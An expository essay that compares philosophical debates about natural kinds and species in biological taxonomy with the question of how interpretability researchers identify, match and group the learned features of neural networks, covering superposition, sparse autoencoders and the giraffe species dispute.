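# Natural kinds in biological taxonomy and the classification of learned neural network features

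## What is being sorted when researchers group a network's features?

Biological taxonomy sorts organisms into groups such as species, genera and families. Biologists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether these groups are natural kinds, meaning groups whose boundaries reflect the structure of the world and not only the interests of the people who classify. The opposing view, conventionalism, holds that people draw up classifications for their own purposes and that none is more natural than the others. Researchers who study artificial neural networks now face a similar disagreement. They look inside a trained network for features, which are properties the network represents or computes with, such as a curved edge in a picture or a mention of a particular bridge in a text. They count these features, compare them between networks and group them into families. It is unclear how far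 the resulting catalogues describe the networks and how far they reflect the researchers' tools and choices.

Grouping a network's features is part of interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and how they produce their outputs. The field exists because nobody writes a network's inner workings by hand. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how a network learns but not what it learns.

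### Activations, neurons and directions

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them and applies a simple function to each sum. A common function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts the weights. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations, and each position in this output list is a neuron. A layer of 500 neurons therefore turns every input into 500 activations, which can be treated as a point in a 500-dimensional space with one axis per neuron.

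Some neurons come close to standing for one feature, but others do not. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that respond to curves of about 60 pixels' radius at a particular orientation. The same network has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether these share some subtle property, the researchers optimised images to increase the neuron's activation. The images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which have nothing in common. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

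Polysemantic neurons are one reason to look at directions instead of single neurons. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of neurons, like an arrow in the activation space. A single neuron is the special case where all the weight is on one axis. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result near the list for "queen", as if one direction corresponded to gender and another to royalty.

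In some parts of a network, there is no reason to prefer the neuron axes. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue in *Toy Models of Superposition* that if a random linear transformation is applied to the word embeddings and undone in the weights that follow, the network behaves exactly as before, although every axis now means something different. The axes of such a space are a matter of convention, like the grid lines on a map. Axes are special where a function such as the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, but even there features need not line up with them.

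The idea that features correspond to directions is an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues regard it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. They cite exceptions, including features that spread over several interacting subspaces.

### Three features in two dimensions

An *n*-dimensional space can contain at most *n* directions that are all at right angles to one another. A network can represent more than *n* features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. A small example adapted from *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how this works.

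Suppose a layer has two neurons and must carry three features, A, B and C. Give each feature an arrow of length 1, at 120 degrees to the other two:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron's activation changes with all three features, so that neuron is polysemantic. If A is present with strength 2 and B and C are absent, the layer's activations are (2, 0). We can read the features back by taking the dot product of the activations with each arrow, which means multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the products. This gives 2 for A, −1 for B and −1 for C. The two negative values are interference, caused by the overlap of the arrows rather than by B or C. A ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, leaves the correct strengths of 2, 0 and 0. The same method works whenever only one feature is present, whatever its strength.

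Reading features with dot products fails when features occur together. If A and B are both present at strength 2, the activations are (1, 1.73) and the dot products with the three arrows are 1, 1 and −2, so both features are read at half their true strength. If all three features are equally strong, the arrows cancel to (0, 0), and no method of reading the activations can distinguish that input from one with none of the features.

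Superposition is therefore useful only when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Elhage and colleagues showed that networks can learn such arrangements through training alone. They trained small networks on artificial data with known features to compress the features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. In one setup, networks with a final ReLU had two dimensions for five features. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80 per cent sparsity it kept four, as two pairs of opposite arrows, and at 90 per cent it kept all five, as a pentagon. Networks without the final ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions.

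In one layer of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no such neuron, and the car feature is spread over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. Since cars and dogs seldom appear in the same spot, later layers can still tell them apart.

In the artificial experiments, the researchers knew the features because they had made them. No one knows the features of a large language model (a network trained to predict text) in this way, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition in these models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Shi and colleagues give a counterexample with two features whose arrows are at right angles to each other and at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Both neurons respond to both features, yet the features do not overlap.

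### Sparse autoencoders and their latents

If superposition is common, researchers looking for a network's features have to recover overlapping directions from the activations alone. A widely used tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network trained to reconstruct the first network's activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned list, called a dictionary. Each item, with its activation pattern and direction, is called a latent.

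Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe a standard version, which they applied to Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that the company Anthropic released in 2024. They recorded the activations *x* at the model's middle layer. The SAE's encoder computes an activation for each latent *i*, using learned weights *eᵢ* and a learned constant *cᵢ*:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

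The decoder then adds up the latents' directions *dᵢ*, each multiplied by its latent's activation, plus a constant *b*, to give a reconstruction:

x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Training adjusts all the weights to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average over the recorded activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation of the latents and so favours reconstructions that use few of them. It includes the length of each direction, ‖dᵢ‖, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by halving every activation and doubling every direction, without changing the reconstruction. The researchers choose the size of the dictionary and the number λ, which sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity.

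Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on any one token (a word or piece of a word), and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, one latent's strongest activations are nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, and weaker ones occur on other landmarks and similar bridges. The smallest dictionary has a latent for popular tourist attractions, including the Golden Gate Bridge.

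Templeton and colleagues, like many researchers, call these latents "features", but whether a latent matches one of the network's features has to be inferred. The training objective rewards only accurate and sparse reconstruction, and no term in it measures whether the network uses a given direction. Shi and colleagues note that an SAE can score well and still divide one of the network's features among several latents. They also report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values came close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. About 65 per cent of the latents in the 34-million dictionary were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so the number of latents is not a count of the network's features. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, conclude that an SAE gives a sparse description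 of the activations without showing that the description is the only one.

### What researchers have meant by "feature"

Part of the difficulty is that the word has had several meanings, and people who disagree about how to count features sometimes have different things in mind:

- Any function of the input that yields a single number. This is the glossary definition in *Zoom In*. Elhage and colleagues found it too broad, since "cat" and "car" look like features while "cat plus car" looks like a mixture of two.
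- A property of the input that people can understand. Elhage and colleagues objected that a network that predicts protein structures might rely on a chemical pattern nobody yet understands.
- A property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. Elhage and colleagues worked with this definition, though they admitted that it is slightly circular.
- A unit of an SAE, as in *Scaling Monosemanticity*.
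- A subspace of the activation space, whether or not it means anything to people, which is the usage of Joshi and colleagues.
- A geometric structure in the activation space whose activity both predicts a concept and has a causal effect on its expression, which is the definition of Barez and colleagues.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the confusion to a distinction philosophers of mind draw between a representation's vehicle and its content. The vehicle is the thing inside the system, such as a neuron or a direction, and the content is what it represents, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Two networks may represent the same content with quite different vehicles, so sorting by content can produce different groups from sorting by vehicle. This report defined a feature at the outset as a property *as a network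 represents or computes with it*, so evidence about only the content, or only a direction, is not enough to identify one.

### Individuation, matching and grouping

Talk of "classifying features" covers three tasks, each with its own kind of evidence.

Individuation means deciding what counts as one feature, and researchers do this by sorting inputs, much as taxonomists sort specimens. They gather the pictures or passages on which a neuron or a latent is active and ask whether these are all cases of one thing. Olah and colleagues tested curve detectors with photographs and with synthetic images in which they varied the orientation, the curvature and the background. The neurons fired near the expected orientation and did not fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners. The researchers did not count units that respond to circles, spirals or S-shapes as curve detectors, although those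 units make use of curves. The grouping is less clear for dog heads in InceptionV1, which detects left-facing and right-facing heads along separate pathways and then combines them in neurons that respond to both. One could count one dog-head feature there, or two, or three, and lumpers and splitters in biology disagree over the same kind of choice.

Matching is a different problem, which is deciding when a feature on one list is the same as a feature on another. Here the specimen is a training run. Two SAEs trained on the same network from different seeds (random starting points) produce two dictionaries, and researchers have to decide which latents correspond. Training a whole network again raises the same problem for the features of the two networks. Two features can correlate closely and still differ in important ways, so correlation, the obvious guide, can mislead. *Zoom In* gives the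 example of a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies, which would be active on many of the same photographs.

Researchers group features they already accept as distinct into families. A family is a pattern in what a network contains, so each network is a specimen in which the pattern may or may not hold. Olah and colleagues define a family as a set of features in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing. When they rotated an image of a curve, one detector gradually stopped responding as the detector for the next orientation became active, and together the detectors covered the full 360 degrees. They found a similar family of high-low frequency detectors, neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other, as occurs where a sharp object is in front of a blurred background.

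Researchers who report that "the same features" appear in different networks often don't say which of these tasks they carried out. If two networks both have curve detectors, the family has recurred, but the individual detectors may not match one to one, since one network might divide the circle into eight orientations and the other into ten. A mistake in one task can also cause mistakes in the others. If an SAE has split a single feature among three latents, a comparison with another dictionary will find latents with no match, and a search for families will find a family of three where the network has one feature.

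### Parts of organisms, not organisms

In the comparison with taxonomy, the network corresponds to the organism, and a feature is more like a wing or a cell. Unlike an organism, a feature has no offspring and exists only inside a network, where earlier parts supply its input and later parts use its output. A network trained from scratch forms its own features from random weights, much as each embryo grows its own wings.

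Olah (2021), in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, a self-described rough note, compares interpretability researchers to early anatomists performing the first dissections, with features and circuits in place of tiny veins. In this analogy, comparing several networks resembles taxonomy and comparative anatomy. Olah also tries comparing features to genes, and to species that compete for a niche. The species analogy is less suited to classification, because a species has many members related by descent and a feature in a single network has no such population. It has some appeal as an account of training. If two circuits compute nearly the same thing, the better one may gradually deprive the other of the signal that maintains it, until the weaker circuit's neurons become free for other work. Closer precedents for classifying features are the ways biologists sort bones, organs and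 types of cell.

*Zoom In* defines a circuit as a set of features together with the weights that connect them. Olah and colleagues presented the study of circuits as a "cellular biology of deep learning". They recalled that Theodor Schwann made three claims about cells in 1839. Two have lasted, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. In the same spirit, they offered three speculative claims about networks: that features are the fundamental units and correspond to directions, that weights join features into circuits, and that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks.

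The comparison with cell biology depends on the claim that different networks learn analogous features. Olah and colleagues asked readers to imagine that every species had cells with entirely different organelles and proteins. A general science of cells would then make little sense, and biologists might study only a few species that mattered to them for other reasons. If networks share features, researchers could hope for something like a periodic table of visual features. If they mostly do not, researchers would have to study a handful of socially important models one at a time. Olah and colleagues thought that circuits research could survive that outcome in a narrower form. In 2020, they described their evidence for shared features as anecdotal.

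Even if the parts were shared, researchers would still have to decide how finely to divide them. Williams and colleagues observe that biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules without assuming that one level is the correct one, and they doubt that a network has a single true decomposition either. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

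The question is whether any grouping of a network's features is objective, as natural kinds are supposed to be, or whether all such groupings are conveniences that depend on researchers' tools and aims. Three tests are relevant: whether researchers get the same grouping when they repeat the procedure, whether the grouping supports predictions beyond the data that produced it, and whether causes in the network hold its members together.

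## What would make a group a natural kind rather than a convenience?

A chemist who groups all samples of zinc together and a dealer who groups all cars made in Germany are both classifying sensibly, unlike someone who arbitrarily groups Trajan's column, the number two and Julius Caesar. But the dealer's group reflects human interests, while the chemist's seems to reflect a division in nature. These examples, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), show that a group can be orderly, useful and widely accepted without being natural. Philosophers disagree about what more a natural kind needs, and some doubt that any group has it.

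### Essences

Essentialists hold that a natural kind has an essence, which is a property or set of properties shared by all its members and nothing else. Wilson, Barker and Brigandt, in *When Traditional Essentialism Fails*, add that on the traditional view the essence also causes the traits typical of the kind, and knowing it helps people explain and predict those traits. The chemical elements fit this view well. Every gold atom has 79 protons, no other atom does, and gold's atomic structure explains why it melts at the temperature it does. The boundaries between elements are also sharp, since no atom can have a number of protons between chlorine's 17 and argon's 18.

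People can use the name of a kind long before they know its essence. The philosopher Saul Kripke imagined discovering that gold's yellow colour had always been an optical illusion. We would conclude that gold had never been yellow, not that gold had never existed. Something that looked exactly like gold but had a different atomic number would not be gold.

Species do not have essences of this sort. No stretch of DNA is found in all members of the fruit fly species *Drosophila melanogaster* and in nothing else. Evolution can remove a typical trait without producing a new species, so the trait is not necessary for membership. Internal similarity is not sufficient either, because a cat-like animal that evolved separately on another planet would not be a cat. Wilson and colleagues think the underlying problem is variation. Natural selection acts on differences between the members of a population,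 so a biologist cannot ignore the differences between tigers the way a physicist ignores the differences between electrons.

An essentialist can reply that a species has a historical essence: descent from a particular ancestor. This fits cladistics, the classification of organisms by common descent, but it gives up the idea that an organism's internal properties determine its species. Serpico and Guala (2025), in *Natural Kinds as Homeorhetic Dynamic Systems*, report that philosophers of science have largely abandoned essentialism and that some doubt it even for chemical substances.

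### Clusters of properties held together by causes

The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed the most prominent replacement. On Boyd's account a natural kind is a homeostatic property cluster, a set of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. The account has four parts:

1. A set of properties tends to occur together. Dogs usually have four legs, two eyes and one mouth, but a dog that has lost a leg is still a dog, so no single property is required.
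2. Something causes the properties to occur together. For dogs the causes include shared ancestry, similar development and similar environments. Boyd calls these causes homeostatic mechanisms but uses the word "mechanism" loosely, for anything that makes the cluster recur.
3. Because of these causes, people can use the group for reliable inference and explanation.
4. The cluster and its mechanisms together define the kind. Researchers have to discover what belongs in the definition, some cases may remain borderline, and both the cluster and the mechanisms may change over time.

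Human height shows how such a mechanism can allow exceptions but keep them rare. Children inherit their basic build from their parents, and few parents are taller than 2.5 metres. Mutations and disorders of the pituitary gland occasionally produce much taller people, but the complications often shorten their lives, and they are less likely to have children.

In Boyd's account, a group's boundaries depend on both the world and human interests. People first decide what they want to use a group for, such as making predictions in medicine or ecology, and then look for the causal structure that makes this use possible. Critics have asked whether convention also enters when researchers decide where one mechanism ends and another begins. The philosopher Matthew Slater would drop mechanisms and require only that the cluster be stable.

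Ereshefsky and Reydon (2014), in *Scientific kinds*, object that Boyd's theory fits too few of the kinds that scientists use. One of their examples is the most widely accepted definition of a species in microbiology. Microbiologists first build a family tree from a common and stable genetic marker. They then measure how well the DNA of two microbes binds together, and usually require 70 per cent similarity to place them in the same species. Finally, they compare as many observable characters as they can. The 70 per cent threshold is roughly where genetic and observable similarities tend to coincide, and is not derived from any theory. The definition is meant to give microbiologists stable groups that they can readily identify, so it does not mention causes that hold a species together.

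Biologists identify genes partly by what they do, but one stretch of DNA can contribute to several products, and several separate stretches can contribute to a single product. A kind defined by its function may therefore have no single underlying cluster of structural properties.

Members of many kinds also differ from one another in lasting ways. Male and female mammals differ in anatomy and behaviour, and a slime mould spends part of its life as separate amoebas and part as a joined stalk. Boyd suggested including conditional properties in the cluster, such as a trait that an animal has if it is male and in its first moult. Ereshefsky and Reydon reply, using an example from the philosopher P. D. Magnus, that no biological mechanism underlies the claim that a female duck would have a green head if it were male. One could equally say that the Eiffel Tower would be green if it were a male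 duck. *Informationally-Connected Property Clusters, and Polymorphism* proposes using information theory to redefine what it means for properties to occur together, so that species with several forms can count as kinds.

Some groups that biologists reject also qualify as natural kinds under Boyd's theory. When a population splits off from its parent species, the organisms on the two branches may remain almost identical for a long time. Their similarity would place them in one group, but taxonomists who classify by descent count two species.

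Ereshefsky and Reydon propose judging the whole practice of classification. Its sorting rules should serve its aims, its rules or aims should be open to empirical test, and it should not be doing worse than a rival. Early in the nineteenth century, for example, William Macleay arranged animals in nested circles of five, but naturalists did not find the predicted pattern, and classifications based on genealogy did better. Sorting fruit flies by interbreeding likewise did better than sorting them by form, because it revealed that one supposed species was two. These criteria fit scientific practice more closely than Boyd's, but they give up part of what people wanted from natural kinds, since the microbiologists' species meet them even though the 70 per cent line is a choice.

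### Species as individuals

The biologist Michael Ghiselin and the philosopher David Hull responded to the failure of essentialism by denying that species are kinds. In *A Radical Solution to the Species Problem* (1974), Ghiselin compares species in evolution to firms in an economy. In his view, a species has a proper name but no instances or defining properties, and organisms are its parts, not its members. Hull argues in *A Matter of Individuality* that species could not play their role in evolution unless they were historical things with a location in space and time. Gold has no such limits, since an atom with 79 protons would be gold anywhere and at any time.

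In *Taxonomy as the Organization of Knowledge*, Ghiselin (2005) uses political geography to explain the difference between parts and members. Ontario is a part of Canada, but it is not *a* Canada. In the same way, a person is a part of *Homo sapiens* rather than a member of it. Ghiselin accepts that the general category "species" is a natural kind, because there are laws about species in general, but there are no laws of nature about *Homo sapiens*. Knowing a species still helps with prediction, much as knowing someone's personality helps us predict what they will do.

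The account works less well outside taxonomy. Wilson and colleagues point out that ecologists generalise about predators, and molecular biologists about transfer RNA, the molecules that help cells assemble proteins. The world's predators do not together make up one large thing with a birth and a death. Wilson and colleagues doubt the account even for species, because the organisms in a species are scattered and often have no causal contact with one another.

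*In Defence of Classification* (Dupré, 2001) agrees that the things that evolve are individuals but denies that we should call them species. Some American oaks have exchanged genes through hybridisation for long periods yet remained distinct in form. If interbreeding defines a species, these oaks may all be one species, but a forester has good reason to tell them apart.

The distinction between parts and members is also useful for features. A curve detector is a part of the network InceptionV1 and a member of the group of curve detectors. Curve detectors in separately trained networks do not form a larger object, so the group is more like "predator" than like *Homo sapiens*.

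### Many real classifications, or none

Dupré defends promiscuous realism, the view that there are many equally legitimate ways of dividing the world into kinds and that they can cut across one another. Lilies are the standard example. Botanists long placed onions and garlic in the lily family, but cooks don't treat them as lilies. Calla lilies and canna lilies are lilies to a florist but do not belong to the botanical genus *Lilium*. Dupré holds that the cook, the florist and the botanist all track real similarities, and that their different interests determine which similarities matter to them.

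This view makes it hard to explain what is wrong with a bad classification. Dupré accepts both the folk classification of whales as fish and the biological classification of them as mammals. Ereshefsky and Reydon object that the two compete, and that "mammal" belongs to a successful and growing system while "fish" no longer does. Their objection is strongest if both classifications serve the same purpose, but people in a whaling port might group whales with fish because boats catch both, not to describe ancestry. Wilson, in *Promiscuous Realism*, argues that disagreements over species do not force us to accept Dupré's pluralism, since we could instead adopt a conception that integrates the different criteria.

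Conventionalists go further and deny that any of our classifications is naturally privileged. Weak conventionalism holds that natural divisions may exist but our classifications probably don't match them. The philosopher John Locke thought that if species had real essences, these would lie in tiny structures that the science of his time could not observe. Darwin came close to conventionalism about species when he argued that species and varieties differ only in degree.

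Strong conventionalists deny that any natural divisions exist, and hold that scientists construct the chemical elements as much as societies construct social roles. The philosopher Ian Hacking objected that people can invent a category and still find out whether anything falls under it. Paediatricians in Denver introduced the category of child abuse in 1961, and doctors and social workers found many real cases. A British inquiry into reports of satanic ritual abuse substantiated none of them. These examples count against strong conventionalism more than the weak form, because they show that facts about the world can determine whether a category has members, but not that its boundary is natural.

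Chakravartty (2022), in *Last Chance Saloons for Natural Kind Realism*, argues that many recent accounts called realist are realist about something other than kinds. Properties, causes and correlations may all exist whatever anyone thinks about them, but it does not follow that they fall naturally into one privileged set of categories. Similarly, a network may really contain a direction that responds to curves, even though we decide which other directions to group it with.

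### Six criteria applied to features

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists six criteria that philosophers have suggested for natural kinds. Some are more contentious than others, and few biological groups meet them all. A group of features, such as the curve detectors of several image-recognition networks, could meet some of them:

1. *The members share natural properties.* Curve detectors can meet this if the properties may be relational, such as responding to curves and supplying later circle detectors. They would struggle if the properties had to be internal to each feature. The numbers that specify a direction depend on the network's axes, which are arbitrary in some layers.
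2. *The group supports inductive inferences.* A group of features could meet this. Researchers would study some curve detectors and check whether what they learned holds for others that they had not examined.
3. *The group takes part in laws of nature.* This is doubtful for features, and also for species. Even if there are laws of how networks learn, they may concern quantities such as how often a feature occurs, just as the law of gravitation concerns mass and not any kind of object.
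4. *The members form a kind.* White things share a property without forming a kind, and so would all features that are active on more than one input in a hundred. Philosophers have not agreed on what the missing ingredient is. If Boyd is right that a cluster with a common cause supplies it, a group of features could qualify.
5. *Kinds form a hierarchy, so that two kinds overlap only if one contains the other.* Features probably fail this unless researchers favour one way of grouping. A detector for left-facing dog heads belongs with other dog detectors and also with other detectors of left-facing things, and neither group contains the other.
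6. *Kinds are separate, with no smooth transition between them.* Some groups of features might meet this, but directions can vary continuously and so can the strength of a response, as with the Golden Gate Bridge latent and its weaker activations on other landmarks.

Boyd's clusters meet the first, second and fourth criteria and sometimes the third. They need not form hierarchies, and they often have vague boundaries. A group of features that failed the last two criteria could therefore still be natural in the way Boyd thinks species are, though an essentialist who took the chemical elements as the model for natural kinds would reject it.

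### Kinds found only in man-made things

Neural networks exist only because people build them, but that alone does not prevent their features from forming natural kinds. Vitamin C from a factory is the same substance as vitamin C from an orange, though this is an easy case because nature makes it too. Rutherfordium, a heavy element known only from synthesis, is a harder case, but many philosophers would still count it as a natural kind because it has a place in the periodic table. They are less sure about bismuth germanate, an entirely synthetic compound that physicists use in particle detectors.

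Chakravartty separates two ways in which something can depend on minds. A new chemical compound may exist only because someone intended to make it, but once made, it exists whether or not anyone believes in it. Money depends on belief, since nothing would be money if nobody thought of it as money. Features are like the compound. If everyone forgot about InceptionV1's curve detectors, the network would still respond to curves when someone ran it. The network's designers also didn't specify those detectors, which arose in training.

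Latents need more care, because researchers make the SAE as well as the network. Philosophers have discussed a similar worry about laboratory chemistry, where chemists purify substances and create conditions that may never occur in nature. A realist can accept that people produced the sample and still hold that it has properties of its own. Similarly, an SAE might isolate something already at work in the network, or it might produce a division that the network does not use. Only evidence about the network can show which it has done, since the latents' artificial origin is compatible with both.

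### Where the three tests come from

The three tests of whether a group is a natural kind are whether it is reproducible, whether it is useful for prediction and whether it has a causal basis. Philosophers arrive at these tests through different arguments and disagree about which are necessary.

The most widely accepted test is whether a group is useful for prediction. Essentialists expect a kind to support prediction because one essence causes its members' common traits, and Boyd makes reliable inference part of what a kind is for. Promiscuous realists can also accept the test, as long as different groups may support different predictions. Ereshefsky and Reydon disagree because they think taxonomists sometimes want only to record the branches of the tree of life. Chakravartty replies that taxonomists record branches to learn about selection, adaptation and other processes, and that common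 ancestry is itself a basis for inference.

Chakravartty observes that realists and conventionalists both accept this test, treating successful inference as a mark of a genuine kind. Realists explain the success by saying that the group matches a division in nature, while conventionalists say that the group suits our purposes. A group of features that predicted well would not be arbitrary, but conventionalists could accept that result without changing their position.

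Essentialists and followers of Boyd also require a causal explanation of why the members' properties go together, and they expect to find it in the things classified. Ghiselin and Hull ask a different causal question, whether the organisms are parts of one connected historical thing. Slater, like Ereshefsky and Reydon, would allow kinds for which nobody has identified a common cause. For features, a causal test might be whether training produces the members in a similar way, or whether the network uses them similarly.

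If the boundaries of natural kinds are there to be found, as realists hold, competent people working separately should find the same ones. Reproducibility is therefore a test for natural kinds, though none of these accounts defines them by it. The microbiologists whom Ereshefsky and Reydon describe also want reproducible groups, for the more practical reason that they need to know they are talking about the same microbes.

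Agreement between investigators is weak evidence of naturalness when they all use the same rule. Two laboratories that apply the 70 per cent threshold should sort their samples alike, but they would also agree if everyone had chosen 75. Agreement is stronger evidence when the investigators have used different rules. Disagreement is not always evidence against naturalness. A promiscuous realist expects a botanist and a cook to group plants differently, and would worry only if two botanists with the same aim could not reach the same groups.

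### Could a catalogue of features be complete?

Some positions in interpretability research resemble positions in the philosophy of biology. Olah and colleagues hope for a periodic table of visual features, modeled on that of the chemical elements. Barez and colleagues use a definition of a feature that combines prediction with causal effect, as Boyd's account of kinds does. Williams and colleagues are nearer to Dupré because they doubt that there is a single true decomposition. A weak conventionalist could accept Joshi and colleagues' conclusion that an SAE's description may be one of several.

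The most ambitious position, the strong feature hypothesis, is that a large enough catalogue of simple features would describe a network completely. Researchers have found that networks represent many things as directions, but the hypothesis requires that networks represent everything this way, that their computation consists of operations on these directions, and that each direction has one meaning that people can understand on its own. Few researchers may hold the whole hypothesis, but some plans depend on it. Elhage and colleagues, for instance, raised the possibility of making a network safe by listing all its features and checking them. An incomplete list could still reveal a dangerous feature, but it could not rule out others.

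One objection is that a system can know something without representing it anywhere. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such knowledge tacit. A chess player who knows how a knight moves might consult a stored rule, but would then need to know how to apply it, and a second rule for applying the first would only postpone the problem. At some point the player must be disposed to act correctly without consulting a rule. Similarly, the chess program AlphaZero may rate one move above another because it has searched through many possible continuations. Its choice appears somewhere as a value, but the reason for the choice may not be represented in any single place.

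Those who hope for a complete catalogue can reply that tacit knowledge still works through intermediate steps. AlphaZero's search runs in a program around its neural network, so a catalogue of the network's features would not include it. Inside a network, one layer can influence the next only through activations, and researchers could list the quantities they carry. This reply is good, but it changes the hypothesis. The intermediate quantities may not be simple concepts, and the network's procedure lies in its weights as well as its activations.

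Another objection is that a feature's meaning depends on how the network uses it, an idea that goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks about words. A direction that is active on Arabic text might respond only to the letters of the Arabic alphabet, or it might also depend on grammar, and the label "Arabic" would fit either case. Another direction might count how many times the network has repeated some internal step, like a counter in a computer program. Example texts would not make its meaning obvious, because it corresponds to nothing in the text. A single direction could also have different uses in different contexts.

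The natural response is to record more about each feature, including which earlier features activate it and how it affects later ones. The catalogue would then be more like a wiring diagram, and researchers could describe the counter by its place in it. But they could no longer hope to understand each feature in isolation, and a direction with several uses would need several descriptions.

The remaining objection concerns what counts as a simple concept. "Dog" seems simple, but it covers many breeds, and "greyhound" seems simple too. It is unclear whether a network should have one feature for dogs, one for each breed, or a general feature with adjustments. Suppose that a network represents coloured shapes by combining one of three colours with one of three shapes. Six features are enough, but an SAE with a large dictionary might still learn nine latents, one for each combination, such as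 "red square" and "blue circle". At the extreme, a dictionary could contain a separate latent for every input in its data. Such a dictionary would be like the number system in Jorge Luis Borges's story *Funes the Memorious*, in which every number has its own unrelated name and nobody could do arithmetic.

The example of the coloured shapes also contains the best reply. It assumes that six is the right number of features for that network and nine is not, so it is an objection to careless cataloguing, not to the existence of natural features. The right level of detail depends on how the network divides the work, even if the English word "dog" has no obvious one. Researchers could change the part of the activations that stands for red and see whether the network then treats red squares, red circles and red triangles all as blue. That result would be evidence for a separate colour feature. But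 the reply gives no reason to expect every network to divide its work so neatly, and it implies that a longer catalogue can be worse than a shorter one.

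## Can facts settle whether to lump or to split?

In August 1857 Charles Darwin wrote to the botanist Joseph Hooker that it was good to have both "hair-splitters" and "lumpers". Splitters recognise many species based on small differences, while lumpers recognise fewer, broader ones. A splitter and a lumper may agree about every measurement of every specimen, so it is hard to say what further observation would prove either wrong. Interpretability researchers have the same problem when a large dictionary has five latents where a smaller one has only one.

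### One species of giraffe or several

For about fifty years most zoologists recognised a single species of giraffe. Earlier naturalists had proposed two, citing differences in coat pattern, horn shape and skull, but Dagg and Foster replied that such traits vary widely within populations as well as between them. Using genetic data, Brown and colleagues later proposed at least six species, and Fennessy and colleagues proposed four.

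In *A comparative approach for species delimitation based on multiple methods*, Petzold and Hassanin (2020) reanalysed DNA from all nine giraffe subspecies, including 21 stretches of nuclear DNA from 137 animals. Depending on the statistical method, the data supported anything from two species to six. Petzold and Hassanin favour three, partly because each of the three has several genetic changes that its members share and other giraffes lack. The reticulated giraffe has no such changes in the nuclear DNA they examined, so they do not count it as a species, although it forms a separate branch in the family tree they built from the same DNA. The dispute is over whether forming a separate branch is enough to make a group a species.

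In August 2025, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the Red List of threatened species, split the giraffe into four species. Mongabay's *Giraffe is now officially four species* lists them as the northern, reticulated, Masai and southern giraffes. IUCN's *An Evaluation of the Taxonomic Status of Giraffe (Giraffa spp.)* (2025), the review behind the decision, drew on genetics, anatomy and geography, and its compilers expect to revise the scheme if new evidence calls for it. Some taxonomists still dispute the number, according to *How new science is changing giraffe conservation*, an article from the animal welfare charity IFAW.

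### What a genetic model detects

Several of the methods that Petzold and Hassanin compared use the multispecies coalescent, which Jiao, Flouri and Yang (2021), in *Multispecies coalescent and its applications to infer species phylogenies*, describe as an extension to several species of a model for one population. The model works backwards in time:

1. Take two copies of the same stretch of DNA from two animals, and trace each copy back through the generations until the two lines meet in a common ancestor.
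2. If both animals come from one population that mates at random, the lines may meet in any past generation.
3. If the animals come from two populations that stopped interbreeding at some date, the lines can meet only before that date.
4. Since different stretches of DNA have different histories, repeat this for many of them. A program such as BPP then calculates how probable the observed sequences are if there is one population and if there are two.

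Biologists who use the multispecies coalescent model to delimit species treat each population it separates as a species. Jeet Sukumaran and Lacey Knowles tested this step in 2017 on simulated organisms whose true species they knew. In their simulation, populations split from one another and each new population could later become a full species, at a fixed average rate, so one species could contain several populations. They simulated DNA sequences along the tree of populations and analysed them with the program BPP. Its estimates of the number of species were five to 13 times too high, according to the University of Michigan's *Genomic tools for species discovery inflate estimates of species*. The model had detected population structure rather than species. Their 2017 talk, *Multispecies Coalescent Species Delimitation*, suggested "multipopulation coalescent" as a better name. The Molecular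 Ecologist's *False detection of "true" species under the multi-species coalescent model* (2017) reports their advice to add evidence from anatomy, ecology or behaviour before calling a population a species.

Leaché, Zhu and colleagues (2019), a group that includes BPP's developers, confirmed the over-splitting in *The Spectre of Too Many Species* but disputed what it meant. They pointed out that the simulation assigned species status in a separate step that had no effect on the DNA. The same sequences were equally probable whichever populations counted as species, so no method could have recovered the species from them. They also found the simulated speciation unrealistic, because a population could become a species in a single generation and two species could be less than ten generations apart, which no taxonomist would accept.

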